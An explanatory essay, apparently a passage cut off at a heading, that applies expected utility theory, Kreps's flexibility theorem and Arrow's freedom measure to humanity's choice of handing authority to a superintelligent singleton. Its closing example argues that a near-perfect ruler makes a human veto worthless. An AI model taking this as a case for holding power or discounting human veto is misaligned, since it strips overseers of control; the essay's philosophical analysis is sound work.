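# How to value human freedom when weighing rule by a superintelligence with expected utility

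## The choice and the theory used to judge it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. A person who follows it gives each possible outcome of an option a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and prefers the option with the highest total. Economists use the theory to model buyers and investors, and AI researchers use it to specify what an artificial agent should pursue. In principle it also applies to much larger choices, such as whether humans should ever give an AI final authority over their future. A handover is a transfer of this authority that people make by choice. Suppose the AI would probably look after everyone well, while humans left to themselves might do badly and could even die out. Comparing the two options by expected utility requires deciding how good each resulting future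 is, and whether people's freedom in it adds to its value.

The choice is now discussed outside philosophy journals. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied the same day that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

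### Superintelligence and singletons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 1998 as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. His 2005 note *What is a Singleton?*, published in a journal in 2006, defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

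Bostrom meant the concept of a singleton to be broad. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that its followers enforced on everybody. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the economist Wim Naudé uses the word more narrowly, for one superintelligent AI that dominates the planet. From here on, "singleton" has this narrower meaning, because it is the one that matters for a handover. A democratic world republic has only one government, but humans still have the final say, which they would give up in a handover.

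Bostrom's main argument for a singleton, a single agency at the top, is that it could solve coordination problems. Many independent powers may be unable to stop an arms race that none of them wants, or a scramble for space that wastes resources all of them could have used. A singleton could stop both. It could also prevent one state or clique from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against the rest. It need not be obviously oppressive. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and is otherwise virtually undetectable in daily life.

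His main worry is that everyone would depend on one regime. When a state goes bad today, rivals may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people can leave, and better-run societies nearby can serve as a model for reform. None of these remedies exists under a bad singleton. Bostrom added that a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable, in which case people who regretted a handover could not undo it.

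High intelligence does not protect against this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. An extremely capable AI could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. The thesis is about which minds are possible and does not estimate how likely a bad one is, but it implies that even a very intelligent ruler would not have to be kind.

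### The outcomes and an invented example

A free outcome is a future in which humans hold final authority, and a controlled outcome is one in which a singleton holds it. If humans keep authority, the future may be free and flourishing, if they use it well; free and mediocre, with wars and waste that better management would have prevented; or free but failed, in the worst case through extinction. Extinction counts as a free outcome because humans held authority when it happened, but nobody is left to enjoy the freedom, and whether such a future deserves any credit for it is open to argument. If humans hand authority over, the result may be well-run control, in which the singleton looks after people competently, or botched control, in which its goals turn out to be wrong or it pursues good goals disastrously.

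The following invented numbers describe a choice between two options, Keep and Hand over. "Welfare" means how well people's lives go overall, leaving aside any value in ruling themselves.

| Option | Outcome | Probability | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Free and flourishing | 0.6 | 100 |
| Keep | Free and mediocre | 0.3 | 50 |
| Keep | Free but failed (extinction) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hand over | Well-run control | 0.9 | 90 |
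| Hand over | Botched control | 0.1 | 0 |

On welfare alone, Keep scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 75, and Hand over scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81. The example doesn't obviously favour either side. The best future is a free one, and the chance of disaster is the same under both options. Hand over scores higher because it avoids Keep's 30% chance of a mediocre outcome. For simplicity, the example gives botched control the same welfare as extinction, though a stable singleton that kept people alive in misery would be worse than extinction.

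### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for judging such a choice by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results, rather than looking only at the worst or most likely outcome. They began with preferences and derived the utilities from them.

A lottery is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A ≼ B means that a person finds B at least as preferable as A, A ∼ B means that she is indifferent between them, and {pA, (1−p)B} is the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the axioms as follows.

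- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The person can rank any two options, ties allowed.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- **Independence:** if A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and any p. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.
- **Continuity:** if A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B. Some gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good as the thing in between.

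Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, EU(L) = Σ pₖu(Oₖ), where outcome Oₖ has probability pₖ. The function is unique up to its scale and zero point. If u fits her preferences, the functions that fit them are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any real number. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025) proves both the existence and the uniqueness of u in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Objections therefore have to be to an axiom or to how people interpret the utilities, rather than to the mathematics.

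The running example shows where the adding comes from. Flourishing is the top of the scale and extinction is the bottom. Continuity implies that some gamble between these two is exactly as good as the free but mediocre future. Suppose a person thinks that gamble has a 0.5 chance of flourishing. Independence then lets her replace the mediocre future with the gamble wherever it occurs. Keep becomes a 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 chance of flourishing, with extinction otherwise. If she finds well-run control as good as a 0.9 chance of flourishing, with extinction otherwise, and botched control as bad as extinction, Hand over becomes a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of flourishing. Both options are now gambles between the same two outcomes, and she prefers the one with the higher chance of flourishing. The scores of 75 and 81 are these chances as percentages.

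Each axiom has its critics. Completeness requires people to be able to compare two more literate people with two more people who live to sixty, and some doubt that anyone must be able to do this. Whether they are right depends largely on what a preference is. If it is a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, since people will end up choosing something. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement about which option is better, and a person may have no such judgement. Transitivity has a stronger defence. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, B for C and C for A, paying a little for at least one of the trades, and end up with A again but less money.

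The best-known problem for independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. One version of his example uses a lottery with a hundred tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If the $2,400 prize on tickets 35 to 100 is then removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Under independence, removing the same prize from both options should make no difference. But their reason for switching is easy to understand, because the risk of ending up with nothing is worse when one could have had a certainty.

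Most people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which means accepting a small chance of death for $10. This makes one objection to continuity much weaker, namely that few people think they would accept such a gamble. A person who cares about freedom may still have her own reasons to reject completeness, independence or continuity, and the theorem requires all three.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, like the odds of a roulette wheel, but there is no record of past handovers from which to estimate the chance of a botched one. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences among acts, whose outcomes depend on the unknown state of the world, obey a longer list of axioms than theirs, those preferences determine both a probability function and a utility function. The 0.1 for botched control is then somebody's degree of belief. Two people who value every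 outcome alike may still disagree about a handover because one trusts the engineers more.

### What the numbers measure

Utility in this sense represents preferences. A utility of 90 for well-run control represents which gambles a person would accept in its place, not necessarily how happy anyone would be under it. The zero point is arbitrary, so a utility of 0 does not mean that an outcome is worthless. Whether utilities also measure how good outcomes are has been disputed since the 1970s.

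The dispute began with the economist John Harsanyi. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains his best-known result. Suppose that the evaluation of prospects for each person and the moral evaluation of prospects overall both satisfy the four axioms. Suppose also that a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better for someone. Then one prospect is better than another exactly when its sum of individual utilities, on suitable scales, is higher. Harsanyi took this as a proof of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

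Amartya Sen accepted that, on Harsanyi's premises, social welfare would be a linear combination of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but he saw no reason to treat these utilities as quantities of well-being. They might equally be the square roots of well-being. Social welfare would then be higher with five units of well-being for each of two people than with ten for one and none for the other, although a utilitarian should be indifferent because the totals are equal. John Weymark formalized the objection, but later conceded in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that two of Harsanyi's defenders had pointed out. Harsanyi never accepted the objection. He accused Sen of a "camouflage operation", acting as a utilitarian while choosing words that hid the fact.

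In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves sides with Harsanyi for a reason he did not give. She argues that "well-being" had no settled meaning as a quantity before decision theory. People could say which of two lives went better, but the meaning of the word did not determine how much better, and the utility scale is one legitimate way to settle that. She compares this to boxes in a warehouse, a comparison Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow. Everyone can see which box is bigger, but "twice as big" might refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If she is right, Harsanyi did not overlook any further fact about how much better one life is than another.

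The dispute matters for the invented example because it uses welfare numbers as utilities. That is harmless only for someone who is neutral about risks to welfare, and who would therefore consider a certain mediocre future no better than a coin toss between flourishing and extinction. Many people would refuse that coin toss, and they can do so without breaking any axiom, because their utility can be a concave function of welfare, rising more and more slowly as welfare increases.

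This kind of caution cannot explain why someone prefers Keep. With the square root of welfare as utility, Keep scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 7.07 = 8.12, and Hand over scores 0.9 × 9.49 = 8.54. Keep cannot score higher under any other concave curve either. Set the utility of welfare 0 at 0 and of welfare 100 at 1, and let a be the utility of welfare 50. Because the curve is concave, the utility of welfare 90 is at least 0.2a + 0.8, the height of the straight line between the points for 50 and 100. Hand over therefore scores at least 0.72 + 0.18a, against 0.6 + 0.3a for Keep. The difference is at least 0.12(1 − a), which is never negative. A taste for risk does not easily explain the preference either. Hand over still scores higher if utility goes with the square or cube of welfare, and Keep scores higher only from around the fourth power. A person with that utility would give up a safe but mediocre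 future for a one-in-ten chance of flourishing and a nine-in-ten chance of extinction.

So a person who accepts all the figures in the table and still prefers Keep may be responding to something the welfare column leaves out, and is probably not expressing an attitude to risk. The theorem assigns utilities to whole outcomes, which can include more than welfare, so a future in which people govern themselves could have a higher utility than its welfare alone would give it. But the problem may be with expected utility theory itself, and not only with a utility function that leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods and infinite value among the major challenges to the theory, and some people would describe freedom in those terms.

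## Describing outcomes so that being free counts

The simplest way to make freedom count within expected utility theory is to write it into the outcomes. "People's lives go well" becomes "people's lives go well and people govern themselves", and every outcome in which people are free gets the same amount of extra utility. This amount is the freedom weight, λ, measured on the same scale as welfare.

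In the invented example, suppose we add λ to the value of the two free futures in which people survive, and add nothing to extinction. Keep then scores 75 + 0.9λ and Hand over still scores 81, so Keep scores higher if λ is above about 6.7. This breaks no axiom, because the person still maximizes expected utility and just values something besides welfare.

For λ to favour Keep, the description of an outcome has to record who goes on making the decisions after the initial choice. Handing over is itself a choice people make, so if λ goes to every future that people chose at the outset, it also goes to one ruled by a singleton they voted into power. Assuming that disasters get no λ, both options then gain 0.9λ, and Hand over still leads by 6 points.

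### Results and how they come about

The usual terms for this come from Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). A culmination outcome is the final result alone, while a comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to it, including who did the choosing. Sen's example is a garden party with one very comfortable chair. A guest would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she doesn't want to rush for it, so she takes an ordinary one. If outcomes include only who sits where, she seems to choose something she likes less, but her ranking is consistent once they also include how people got their chairs: the best chair at the host's invitation, then an ordinary chair, then the best chair grabbed for herself. The guest is better off when somebody else decides, so comprehensive outcomes do not automatically favour choosing for oneself.

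Some preferences depend on the menu, the set of options open to a person. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) retells an example that Sen published in 1993. A host offers her guest two pieces of fruit and will keep the one he leaves. Between an orange and a big apple he takes the big apple, and between an orange and a small apple he takes the orange. Between the two apples he politely takes the small one. His preferences seem to run in a circle, which transitivity forbids. But taking the big apple and leaving the host an orange differs from taking the big apple and leaving her the small one. Once the outcomes include what he leaves behind, his preferences no longer form a circle.

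Freedom also seems to depend on menus. Two societies might have the same strict limits on travel, but people in the first adopted the limits and could repeal them tomorrow, while people in the second have no say. If nobody in either society wants to travel further, daily life may be identical in both, and only a comprehensive description can record the difference. Such a description doesn't settle how much the power to repeal is worth, which depends on how one ranks menus by the freedom they give.

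### The coin toss and the treat

Two well-known examples seem to show that caring about process breaks the independence axiom. The first is in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond's (1967) comment on Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Society can either give a benefit to one of two people for certain or toss a fair coin to decide which of them gets it. One person benefits either way, so the sum of utilities is the same, but Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the other person a fair chance. He was willing to accept independence for an individual's choices but not for society's, because society also has reason to care how it reaches a result.

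Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a family version of the example. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between Abigail getting it and Benjamin getting it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright.

Let A be "Abigail gets the treat" and B be "Benjamin gets the treat". The mother is indifferent, so A ∼ B. By independence, mixing an even chance of B into both sides leaves her indifferent, so {½A, ½B} ∼ {½B, ½B}. The left side is the coin toss and the right side is just B, so the toss must be as good as giving Benjamin the treat. But she strictly prefers the toss. Utilities can't represent this preference either. If A and B both have a utility of 10, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, and no other utilities for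 A and B can make it higher than both.

The breach of independence disappears if the outcomes include how the mother decided. There are then four outcomes, since each child can get the treat either after a fair toss or on the mother's say-so. Suppose each outcome that follows a toss has a utility of 11 and each direct gift has a utility of 10. The toss then has an expected utility of 11, compared with 10 for a direct gift. Independence no longer implies that the toss and a direct gift are equally good, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two direct gifts.

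In Machina's sequel, the coin lands in Abigail's favour, and Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. By that reasoning she would never stop. She replies that he has had his chance. Machina used the story to argue that people who depart from expected utility theory need not contradict themselves over time, because a risk they have already run can still matter to them. Redescribing the outcomes lets her give the same reply without departing from the theory. Once the coin has landed, giving Abigail the treat is already worth 11, and a second toss would add nothing.

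A preference for self-government can have the same form as the mother's. Suppose people would be equally content with constitution X and constitution Y. A singleton could impose either one or let them vote, and they prefer the vote. This preference violates independence if the only outcomes are X and Y, but not if "X by popular vote" and "X by decree" count as different outcomes.

Freedom is easier to include in outcomes than fairness. The mother would think a draw that gave Abigail a 90% chance less fair than an even one, so the description of her outcomes must include the odds. But a vote is no less free because its result is 90% predictable, so its description must include who decided and what else they could have chosen, but not how likely each result was.

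### How far the method extends

Philosophers have used the same device on whole moral theories. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism counts the same acts as right. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory and build them into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence.

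Dreier later claimed that "each plausible moral view has a consequentialist extensional equivalent", meaning a consequentialist view that gives the same verdict on every act, though perhaps for different reasons. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* discusses this claim. Douglas Portmore defends a similar one, and in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* he objects to textbooks that treat consequentialism and deontology, the ethics of duties and constraints, as mutually exclusive. One complaint against the programme, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentializing, is that the resulting theories are gimmicky.

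Brown proved that the method has limits. He takes an outcome to be an entire possible world, and a moral theory to be a rule that picks out the permissible worlds from any finite set an agent might face. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds whose top-ranked options are always the permissible ones. This holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

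- **Agent neutrality:** the same worlds are permissible for every agent who faces the same set.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every set contains at least one permissible world.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one set, then y is wrong in every set that contains x.

The harder half of the proof constructs the ranking from choices between two worlds. World y ranks at least as high as x if y is permissible when x is the only alternative. Because there are no dilemmas, any two worlds can be ranked. Suppose the ranking is not transitive, so that y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z ranks below x. Then z is wrong when x is the only alternative, and by dominance it is wrong when all three are available. If y were permissible there, dominance would make z wrong against y alone, but z ranks at least as high as y. So y is wrong too and, by the same reasoning,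 so is x. All three options are then wrong, which is a dilemma, so the ranking must be transitive.

Some views about freedom fail these conditions. A view that forbids each generation to surrender its own authority, even to stop two later generations from surrendering theirs, gives different generations different aims. It therefore violates agent neutrality, as do most theories that treat rights as constraints. A view that absolutely forbids both surrendering human authority and risking extinction leads to a dilemma if every available option does one or the other.

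Dominance rules out the more relaxed view that people need enough self-government but not the most they could get. Brown's example concerns well-being, but the same numbers can be used for freedom. Suppose a future is acceptable if it has at least 80% as much self-government as the freest one available. When the options score 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so 100 is acceptable and 80 is not. If an option scoring 60 replaces the one scoring 120, the threshold falls to 80 and both become acceptable. No single ranking fits both choices, because 100 has to rank above 80 in the first and equal to it in the second.

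These limits are less serious for expected utility theory than they may seem, because it requires only that each person's own preferences be orderly. A generation could therefore have a utility function that gives special weight to its own surrender. Brown considers rankings that differ from agent to agent. He objects that many of these rankings would fit the same theory equally well, so there would be no single thing that everyone ought to maximize, but he does not conclude that such theories are incoherent.

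The relaxed view might also be defended on the grounds that a complete description of a world includes the options people had in it. The future scoring 80 is then a different world when the other options differ. If no world ever appears in two sets of options, dominance rules nothing out. Brown rejects rankings that vary with the options available, for the same reason he rejects rankings that vary with the agent. But his proof assumes that any agent could face any set of worlds. He admits that this is unrealistic, and that restricting the choices an agent can face might allow more theories to count as consequentialist.

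### Whether the axioms still forbid anything

If people may distinguish outcomes however they like, they can make any preferences fit the axioms. Suppose someone gives every lottery L a score V(L), for whatever reason. We can redescribe each outcome of L as "this outcome, obtained from L" and set its utility to V(L). The probabilities in L add up to 1, so the expected utility of L is Σ pₖV(L) = V(L). Even someone who ranked the options "Keep" and "Hand over" alphabetically would therefore be maximizing expected utility.

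The philosopher John Broome pressed this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a character called Maurice. As Mamou reports the example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, his preferences are transitive. But if such explanations are always acceptable, transitivity does not rule out any pattern of choices.

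Broome replies that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also offers a version in which people may distinguish outcomes as finely as they like but must be indifferent between them when the difference gives no reason for a preference. On either version, Maurice has to show that avoiding the appearance of cowardice is a good reason to climb a mountain.

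The reply is unwelcome to followers of David Hume, who hold that preferences can be irrational only by conflicting with one another or by resting on false beliefs. Dreier proposed a test in 1996 that they could use. Maurice imagines choosing between mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. If he prefers to stay at home, he does care about what he turns down, and his circle of choices is rational. Mamou objects that a reasonable person can fail the test. Mamou's Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but her reason is that she feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would still rather ski than stay at home, so she fails Dreier's test, although her reasons are no worse than Maurice's. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes the description of a choice as given, and that a separate theory should explain which features matter to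 the person choosing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some accept that any preferences can fit the axioms of expected utility theory. They treat the theory as a way to organize a person's beliefs and desires, which cannot show that anyone is irrational. The theory would then be of little use in an argument about handing power to a superintelligence, where people want to know whether refusing a well-run singleton is a mistake.

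Broome's test gives the theory more content, and self-government plausibly passes it. People under a singleton depend on its goodwill even if it treats them well, and it is reasonable to mind that. Someone who thinks only welfare matters will disagree and regard the free future and the controlled one as the same outcome whenever welfare is equal. The test cannot settle this dispute, but it requires both sides to argue about whether freedom is worth caring about, whereas a purely formal theory would allow either view without argument.

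Once a person has decided which differences between outcomes count, the axioms constrain her choices again. Suppose λ is the same in every free future that people survive, and that she would accept a guaranteed controlled future with a welfare of 60 over a guaranteed free one with a welfare of 50. Then her λ is at most 10, and Keep scores at most 75 + 0.9 × 10 = 84. If the welfare of well-run control rises from 90 to 100, Hand over scores 90 and she has to choose it. She can refuse only by revising her earlier judgement or by showing that freedom is worth more in some futures than in others, and adding to the description of the outcome that this handover feels different isn't enough to show that.

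### Outcomes that could not occur

Detailed outcomes cause a second problem, which is easiest to see in Savage's version of the theory. Savage defines an act as an assignment of an outcome to every possible state of the world. His theory requires a person to have preferences over all such acts, including constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state. Some of these acts are absurd, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

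Broome calls Savage's requirement the rectangular field assumption, because it fills every cell of a table with acts as rows and states as columns. The assumption conflicts with another of Savage's requirements, that outcomes include everything that affects their value. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But then the theory needs an impossible act that yields lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold, and it needs more such acts as outcomes include more detail.

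Outcomes that involve freedom are especially awkward. The constant act for "people freely choose peace" must produce that outcome in every state, including those in which most people want war. Guaranteeing it would require controlling their choice, which would then not be free. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have the same problem. If a singleton draws lots and awards the prizes, "a future that humans chose for themselves throughout" cannot be one of the prizes. Even the mother's redescribed preferences require a sure prize of "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss", although a fair toss cannot be certain to favour Abigail.

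Part of the difficulty comes from imagining that a singleton runs the lottery. The running example needs gambles between human authority and its loss, and such gambles already exist without a singleton. The difficulty also depends largely on whether a person values a condition or a history. The prize in a singleton's lottery could be "People hold final authority from 2100 onwards", if the singleton then stepped down and could not return, but it could not be "People brought this about themselves". Describing freedom as a condition therefore avoids many impossible prizes, but it treats authority people won for themselves the same as authority a singleton gave back, and people may care about the difference.

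Someone who values the history can try to weaken Savage's assumption. Gaifman and Liu (2018) showed in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that two constant acts of unequal value are enough, as long as utilities apply only to finite gambles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Richard Bradley obtained a similar result in 2007 without the rectangular field assumption, by giving the set of prospects more structure. Dreier doubts that preferences over impossible acts are much of a problem.

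Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, is a more thorough remedy. It does not separate acts, states and outcomes. Everything a person evaluates is a proposition, such as "people keep authority", and she needs preferences only among propositions she considers possible. If p can come true in the mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on, its desirability is Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p), the average desirability of those ways, weighted by how likely each is if p is true. The desirability of keeping authority is then an average over the ways people might use it, so nobody has to evaluate a free choice with a guaranteed result. The theory also allows the chance of disaster to depend on the decision itself, as it does in a handover.

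The drawback is that preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities and utilities. In Jeffrey's theory, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. A refusal to hand over power might therefore fit both a high λ with some trust in the singleton and a lower λ with less trust. James Joyce solves this by adding conditions on which events a person considers more likely, so that her beliefs need not be inferred from her preferences alone. For a handover this seems a minor problem, because people can say how likely they think a botched singleton is, and anyone who wants to know how much they value freedom would have to ask them anyway.

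### The cost of each way of valuing freedom

Expected utility theory most easily accommodates the view that human authority is one good among others, with a finite weight. Someone who holds this view has to explain why it is rational to care who governs, and has to accept a handover whenever the gain in welfare is large enough. Someone who also cares how people came to have authority can use Jeffrey's theory, but we may not be able to tell from her choices alone how much of her resistance to a handover comes from love of freedom and how much from distrust. Someone who wants only "enough" freedom can keep a single ranking only if the description of each outcome includes the other options that were available. She also has to explain why the same degree of self-government is worth less when more was available.

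Redescribing outcomes does not help someone who thinks every available option is wrong, because a utility function always makes at least one of a finite set of options best. It helps only partly with an absolute ban on surrendering authority. Dreier's recipe can rank outcomes in a way that represents the ban, by letting any surrender outweigh every other consideration. But expected utility theory also requires continuity, and a person who would not accept even the smallest risk of surrender for any gain in welfare violates that axiom however she describes the outcomes.

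## Keeping options open because we may be wrong

People can value freedom for what it lets them do later, whether or not they also value it for its own sake. Someone who doesn't yet know which future will turn out best has a reason to keep several open. This instrumental value consists of better results, so the welfare figures and probabilities in the invented example should already include it by allowing for people's ability to notice their mistakes and change course. Adding it to the freedom weight λ as well would count it twice.

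### Kreps's theorem

The economist David Kreps gave the standard account of this value. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how a person ranks menus when she will pick one item from the menu at a later date. If she books a restaurant months ahead and knows that she will want fish, a menu is worth as much to her as its best fish dish. If she is unsure, she may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only fish and to a menu with only steak. Kreps asked what such a ranking implies about her. His axioms, in words, are:

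- **Order:** her ranking of menus is complete and transitive.
- **Flexibility never hurts:** a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
- **Useless additions stay useless:** if adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, adding them still makes it no better after the menu has grown in other ways.

Kreps proved that a ranking of menus made up from a finite set of options satisfies these axioms exactly when some function of the following form represents it:

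V(A) = Σₛ max_{a∈A} u(a, s)

Here A is a menu, a is an item on it, and s is a hidden state, meaning one set of tastes the person might have when she chooses. u(a, s) is the utility of item a in state s. In each state she takes the best item available, and the menu's value is the sum of these best utilities. The formula has no separate probabilities because a larger u can stand for a more likely state. Suppose she prefers fish in one state and steak in the other, and in each state the dish she prefers is worth 10 and the other is worth 4. A menu with only fish is worth 10 + 4 = 14, as is a menu with only steak, while a menu with both is worth 10 + 10 = 20.

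Kreps started from a person's ranking of menus and showed that she acts as if she had a list of her possible future tastes. He did not assume that she has one. In 1992 he reinterpreted the result as a model of unforeseen contingencies. A person may know that she is overlooking something important without knowing what it is, and she can express this by giving something up to keep options open. People deciding who should govern the distant future are also overlooking important things they cannot identify.

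### Identifying the hidden states

The same ranking of menus can fit several different sets of hidden states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example with three options, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and a person who prefers longer menus. Her ranking satisfies Kreps's axioms. One set that fits it has three states. In each state a different option is worth 2 and the other two are worth 1, so menus of one, two and three options score 4, 5 and 6. Another set has three states in which the options' utilities are (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2), so the scores are 3, 5 and 6 and the ranking is the same. Someone who likes having many options for its own sake may therefore choose the same menus as someone who is only hedging against a change in her tastes.

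Dekel and colleagues avoided the problem of multiple state spaces by allowing lotteries on the menus. Suppose a menu contains b₁ and an even gamble between b₂ and b₃, and we add an even gamble between b₁ and b₂. The menu's value stays at 5 under the first set of states but rises from 4.5 to 5 under the second, so we can tell from a person's choices among such menus which set fits her. The set is essentially unique as long as each of her possible later preferences obeys expected utility theory. The main extra condition, which is mild, is that she must be indifferent to gaining the option of randomizing among the lotteries already on her menu.

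They also dropped the axiom that extra options never hurt. A person may want fewer options because she expects temptation, would bargain better if she were committed, or finds long menus hard to think about. People might likewise prefer a future in which nobody can build certain weapons, and still want humans to be the ones who remove that option.

The value people place on flexibility depends on how well they foresee their own uncertainty. Ahn and Sarver combine a person's choice of menus with her later choices from them. This lets them identify the probabilities of the hidden states and distinguish people who correctly anticipate their later choices from people who completely overlook some states. People who overlook ways their values could change will undervalue keeping authority.

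### Arrow's theory of freedom

Kreps's theorem is about individual choice, but in 1995 Kenneth Arrow proposed using the same idea as a theory of freedom. *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, Foster's survey of ways to measure freedom, quotes Arrow's view that "the notion of freedom must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". Arrow gave each possible preference j a probability pⱼ and measured the freedom of a menu A by averaging the utility of its best option under each preference, weighted by these probabilities, so that U(A) = Σⱼ pⱼ max_{a∈A} uⱼ(a).

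Foster illustrates the measure with a film fan who is equally likely to want dancing or fighting. A dance film is worth 5 to her if she wants dancing and −5 if she wants fighting. A fight film is worth −3 and 3 respectively, and a mixed film is worth 0 either way. Each film alone has an expected value of 0. A choice between the dance film and the mixed film is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, and a choice between the dance film and the fight film is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 3 = 4. Adding the mixed film to the second pair gains her nothing, because she would never choose it. Freedom in Arrow's sense therefore depends on having an option that suits each of one's possible future selves.

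Arrow insisted that a usable concept of freedom must rank every pair of menus, which requires probabilities and utilities that people can agree on. In 1993, Foster proposed a ranking that needs no probabilities. One menu gives at least as much freedom as another if its best item is at least as good as the other's under every possible preference. This leaves many pairs of menus unranked, but still implies that having two futures open is better than having only one if each might prove best. Arrow (2006) later gave the flexibility interpretation only mild support in *Freedom and Social Choice*.

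On any of these accounts, flexibility is valuable only if the person learns her preferences after picking a menu and before picking an item from it. If she already knows them when she picks the menu, only the best item counts, and if she learns them after picking the item, she cannot use what she learns. But the formulas of Kreps and Arrow do not require her to pick the item herself. Anybody who knew the state and wanted the best for her could pick the same one.

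### A ruler who knows better

Suppose humanity will have to choose between two ways of living, X and Y. One will prove right and is worth 10, and the other is worth 0. At present, each is equally likely to be the right one.

| Who chooses | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, committing now | 0.5 | 5 |
| People, after learning more | 0.8 | 8 |
| A well-meaning ruler, after learning more | 0.95 | 9.5 |

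Keeping both options open raises expected value by 3 points, from 5 to 8, if people make the later choice themselves, and by 4.5 points if the ruler makes it. On these figures, judged by results, the ruler is better by 1.5 points.

A human veto could improve on the ruler's choices. If the ruler chooses correctly with probability r, and people veto all of its wrong choices and none of its right ones, the veto adds 10(1 − r) points. That is 0.5 when r is 0.95, 0.1 when r is 0.99, and 0 when r is 1. Real people would also veto some correct choices, so the actual gain is smaller and may be negative. As a well-meaning ruler's knowledge of what is good for people becomes perfect, the instrumental value of human authority over it disappears. Somebody still has to be able to switch between X and Y, so flexibility remains valuable, but people no longer need to hold that power themselves. Anyone who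 would still refuse such a ruler must value freedom for its own sake.

### The ruler's goals

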